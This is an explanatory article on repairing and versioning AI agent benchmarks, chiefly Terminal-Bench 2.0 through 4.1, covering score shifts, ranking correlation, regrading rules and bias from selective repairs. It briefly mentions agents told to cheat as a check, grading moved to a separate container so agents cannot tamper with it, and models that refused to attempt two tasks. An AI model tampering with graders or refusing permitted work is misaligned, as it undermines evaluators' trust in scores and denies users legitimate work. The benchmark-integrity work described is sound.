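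The workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of repairs, a precision of 57.1 percent. It missed eight other tasks on the list, giving a recall of 71.4 percent. These figures may be too favourable because the workflow had helped to produce the list.

A second test avoided this problem. The researchers ran the workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, and people reviewed all 34, including those the workflow had not flagged. The reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags, a precision of 86 percent. They also found at least three faulty tasks it had missed, so its recall was at most 80 percent. One had a wrong reference answer, and another had a grader that gave inconsistent verdicts.

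### How the repairs changed the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The published pass rates imply that changes on the 28 repaired tasks raised the average score on the whole suite by about 4 points. Five tasks accounted for 63 percent of the total change in pass rates. On one of them, `polyglot-c-py`, the pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent after a repair to the tests alone, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

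Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. The largest fall, from 53 to 37 percent, was on `overfull-hbox`, where a broken setup had left the old grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong answers. Some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance, since pass rates also fell by 5 to 7 points on three tasks where the only listed change was to the reference solution, which agents never see.

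The repairs affected agents unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points and rose three places, according to Terminal-Bench's release notes. The two weakest agents lost ground. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs made little difference to agents that would have failed those tasks anyway.

### What a stable ranking excuses

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, with a 95 percent interval from 0.881 to 0.979. If no agents are tied, the correlation is:

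ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the number of places an agent moved. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved √(48/19), or about 1.6 places. Some of that movement would have happened without any repairs, since agents with similar scores swap places between runs.

The correlation supports earlier conclusions about agents whose scores were far apart. A team that chose an agent scoring 75 percent over one scoring 45 has little reason to reconsider. But 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions, which would have kept the rankings similar even if the repairs had reordered the agents on the other 28. A correlation calculated on those 28 tasks alone would be a stricter test.

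A stable ranking also doesn't make the old scores accurate. If a repair added 10 points to every agent's score, the correlation between old and new scores would be 1, but every old score would still have been 10 points too low. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 80 percent before an agent can issue refunds. It would wrongly refuse an agent that scored 74 percent because of faulty tasks, whatever the agent's rank.

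The correlation also doesn't settle comparisons between models with similar scores. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents far more time per task, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result hardly changed. Anyone who had chosen between those two models based on version 2.0 would have reason to reconsider.

### Versions 3.0 and 4.0

Version 3.0, released in July 2026, brought harder tasks and moved grading to a separate container. According to Terminal-Bench, the grader runs there after the agent has finished. Harbor, the software that runs the trials, copies the agent's files into that container. The agent can't tamper with the grader, and the saved files are available if somebody later repairs the tests. The drawback is that the grader has access only to the copied files, not to everything in the agent's container (Harbor, 2026).

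The new tasks had passed a long series of checks. The reference solution had to pass, while an agent that did nothing and agents that reviewers had told to cheat had to fail. But Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, found that a few of the hardest tasks were impossible as written. His article, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), describes instructions that conflicted with the grader and time limits too short for the work. He also ran reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single run would have missed. The task authors received his findings and fixed many of the problems before version 3.0 came out and others in time for 4.0.

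Version 4.0 followed in August. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose resource limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely reach.

The team repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, which the team defined as every model in the latest generation of every family solving the task five times out of five. Models refused to attempt two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

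Scores from different versions can reverse a comparison. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives these results:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% |

Opus 5 led Fable 5 by about 9 points on both versions. But comparing Fable 5's score on 4.0 with Opus 5's score on 3.0 would put Fable 5 ahead. The table also shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly tied on 3.0 but 7 points apart on 4.0. Terminal-Bench advises developers to cite the exact version and compare scores only within its leaderboard.

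### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Since 4.0, the version number has indicated what to do with old trials.

| Number that rises | What changed | Old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Anything the agent works with, such as the instruction, tools or time limit, or the set of tasks | Rerun |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Regrade the saved outcomes |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, or a repair that can't affect scores | Reuse |

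Each task has its own version number, and the suite's number follows the largest change to any task. A change to the suite's first number therefore doesn't require rerunning every task. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends reusing trials where possible, regrading them where that isn't enough, and rerunning only as a last resort.

These rules did not exist when version 2.1 came out. Under them it would have been 3.0, because 17 of the 28 repairs changed the instruction, environment or resource limits. Six others changed the tests, and five changed only the reference solution. The evaluator has to classify such changes carefully. For example, `overfull-hbox` is listed among the repairs that changed only the reference solution, but its old grader had been accepting wrong answers, so reusing its old trials would have kept undeserved passes.

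Version 4.1 has since appeared. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, a summary of other leaderboards gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 65.8 percent on 4.1 and 64.8 percent on 4.0. The difference is well within the ±3.1 points reported for the 4.0 score. If the version number follows the rule, the upgrade to 4.1 required at most regrading.

Regrading is possible only if the original trial saved everything the new grader needs. For example, a new check of the refund agent's messages can't run on trials that saved only the database. Harbor's *Regrade* explains that the program refuses such trials and saves each new verdict in a separate record, leaving the old one unchanged. Harbor's developers describe a regrade as a prediction of the result the trial would have had with the new grader. That is reasonable when the agent never saw the old tests, but an agent that could run them and respond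 to failures might have worked differently with new ones.

Suppose the shop has tested ten agents on 100 tasks with five trials each. At $4 per trial, those 5,000 trials cost $20,000. The evaluator now makes these changes:

| Change | Tasks | Old trials | What to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction now names the order | 8 | 400 | Rerun at $4 each | $1,600 |
| The grader now ignores declined attempts | 12 | 600 | Regrade at 5 cents each | $30 |
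| Corrected documentation, or no change | 80 | 4,000 | Reuse | $0 |
| Total | 100 | 5,000 | | $1,630 |

The update costs about 8 percent as much as starting again. If the evaluator also doubled the time limit on every task, they would have to rerun all 5,000 trials. It is therefore cheaper to make suite-wide changes together, as Terminal-Bench did in 4.0. According to Snorkel AI, running one agent on all of that version's tasks cost between about $100 and $9,600.

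Combining old and new trials can introduce a different error, because the company hosting a model may have changed it in the meantime. Rerunning a few unchanged tasks would reveal a large change in performance. If a model is no longer available, the evaluator can regrade its old trials but can't rerun them. The fairest comparison then uses only the tasks whose old trials are still valid.

### Revising after seeing the results

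People notice some faults in a criterion only when they read what agents produce. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners as they developed graders for the output of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. They found that some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, which makes it hard to write a complete set in advance.

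People also revise harder judgements. The AI safety researchers in the later study by Baig and colleagues revised theirs after discussing their scores. Terminal-Bench releases tasks early and updates them often, partly because it expects new agents to keep finding valid solutions and readings of the instructions that nobody had considered.

Changing a criterion after reading outputs can improve an evaluation, but changing it halfway through grading can bias the comparison. Suppose an evaluator reads 40 replies from agent A and passes those that promise the refund "in five days". While reading agent B's replies, they notice that the policy specifies five working days and start failing the same promise, so B scores lower for wording that passed when A used it. The evaluator should settle the criterion on a separate batch of replies, then regrade all the replies from both agents in random order.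 If the agents couldn't have learned the new requirement from their instructions, the evaluator should also rerun the trials.

A greater danger is looking for faults only when a score is disappointing. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 70 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects five of each agent's successes, on different tasks for each agent. Both score 65 percent. B's developers, hoping for a better result, investigate only B's failures and correctly repair the five faults that affect B. B now scores 70 percent and A still scores 65, although the agents are equally good and every repair was justified.

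Regrading A with the repaired graders won't remove this lead, because the faults that hurt A are still there. The evaluator has to search for faults in the same way for both agents, including faults that cause undeserved passes.

### Safeguards

Evaluators should write down the reason for each change before anyone calculates its effect on the scores. The reason should refer to the instruction, the environment or the criterion, since the best agent failing a task is grounds for investigating it but not for changing the grader. Buchanan and colleagues had such a rule for resource limits. Where a limit was too tight, they aimed to set it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. When a repair made a task easier or harder, they recorded the change instead of adjusting the task to restore its old pass rate.

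Written records also help people who later need to know what changed. The two published accounts of version 2.1 don't quite match. The release notes list nine tasks affected by outside changes, while the paper lists 12. They also describe different faults in the task `query-optimize`. According to the release notes, the tests expected output for a different database system from the one in the instruction, while according to the paper, they required the database file to stay unchanged, a requirement missing from the instruction. Both faults may have existed, but a reader can't tell from these accounts. For 4.0, Terminal-Bench keeps a list of changes with each task and publicly shows which reported faults it confirmed.

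The people who approve a repair shouldn't know which agent it helps. They can judge the outcomes with the agents' names removed, alongside known wrong solutions and outcomes that the repair doesn't affect. This works less well with transcripts, because reviewers can often recognise an agent's harness by its commands. The best substitute for anonymity is then a reviewer who works for neither agent's developer.

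As a further check, the evaluator can hold out some tasks at random, so that nobody reads their trials or repairs the tasks until the revision is finished. If B gains a large lead on the revised tasks but has none on the held-out ones, selective repairs may be the cause. With few tasks, this check can detect only severe cases. For the invented agents whose gap varied by 20 points from task to task, with five trials per task, B's lead has a standard error of 5.0 points on 30 held-out tasks and 3.3 points on the other 70. The two leads would have to differ by about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

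Finally, the evaluator should publish each agent's old and new scores together, with the numbers of tasks repaired and removed. A separate score on the unchanged tasks is also useful. If an agent gains 6 points overall but nothing on those tasks, the repairs probably caused the gain.

### When to retire an evaluation

Some suites have to be retired despite repairs, for example because the best agent is already close to the highest possible score. Suppose the best agent scores 94 percent on 100 tasks, and an audit finds four that no agent can pass and nobody can repair. A better agent could score at most 96 percent, a gain of 2 points. If the smallest difference that matters is 5 points, the suite can no longer show an improvement that large.

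Terminal-Bench reached a similar stage quickly. When Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) presented version 2.0, the best agents scored below 65 percent. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 87.4 percent on the repaired version 2.1, which Snorkel AI now lists as archived. Some of the rise comes from the repairs, but most of the top agents' room for improvement is gone.

Developers should also retire an evaluation if its solutions have spread widely enough that agents can pass from memory, or if it tests work that users no longer need. Cost alone can also be a reason to replace it. If every release of an outside package breaks more tasks, and each repair requires new trials, building a smaller suite with fixed dependencies may be cheaper than continuing to repair the old one.

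Terminal-Bench argues that developers should replace individual tasks continuously instead of discarding whole suites. This keeps the tasks that still work and avoids months of rebuilding. But after enough replacements, the first and latest versions may have no tasks in common, and a rising score could come from easier tasks or better agents. To track progress over several years, the evaluator can run a few older, unchanged agents on each new version. If those agents gain 6 points, a new agent's 6-point gain over the old leaderboard is no evidence of progress.
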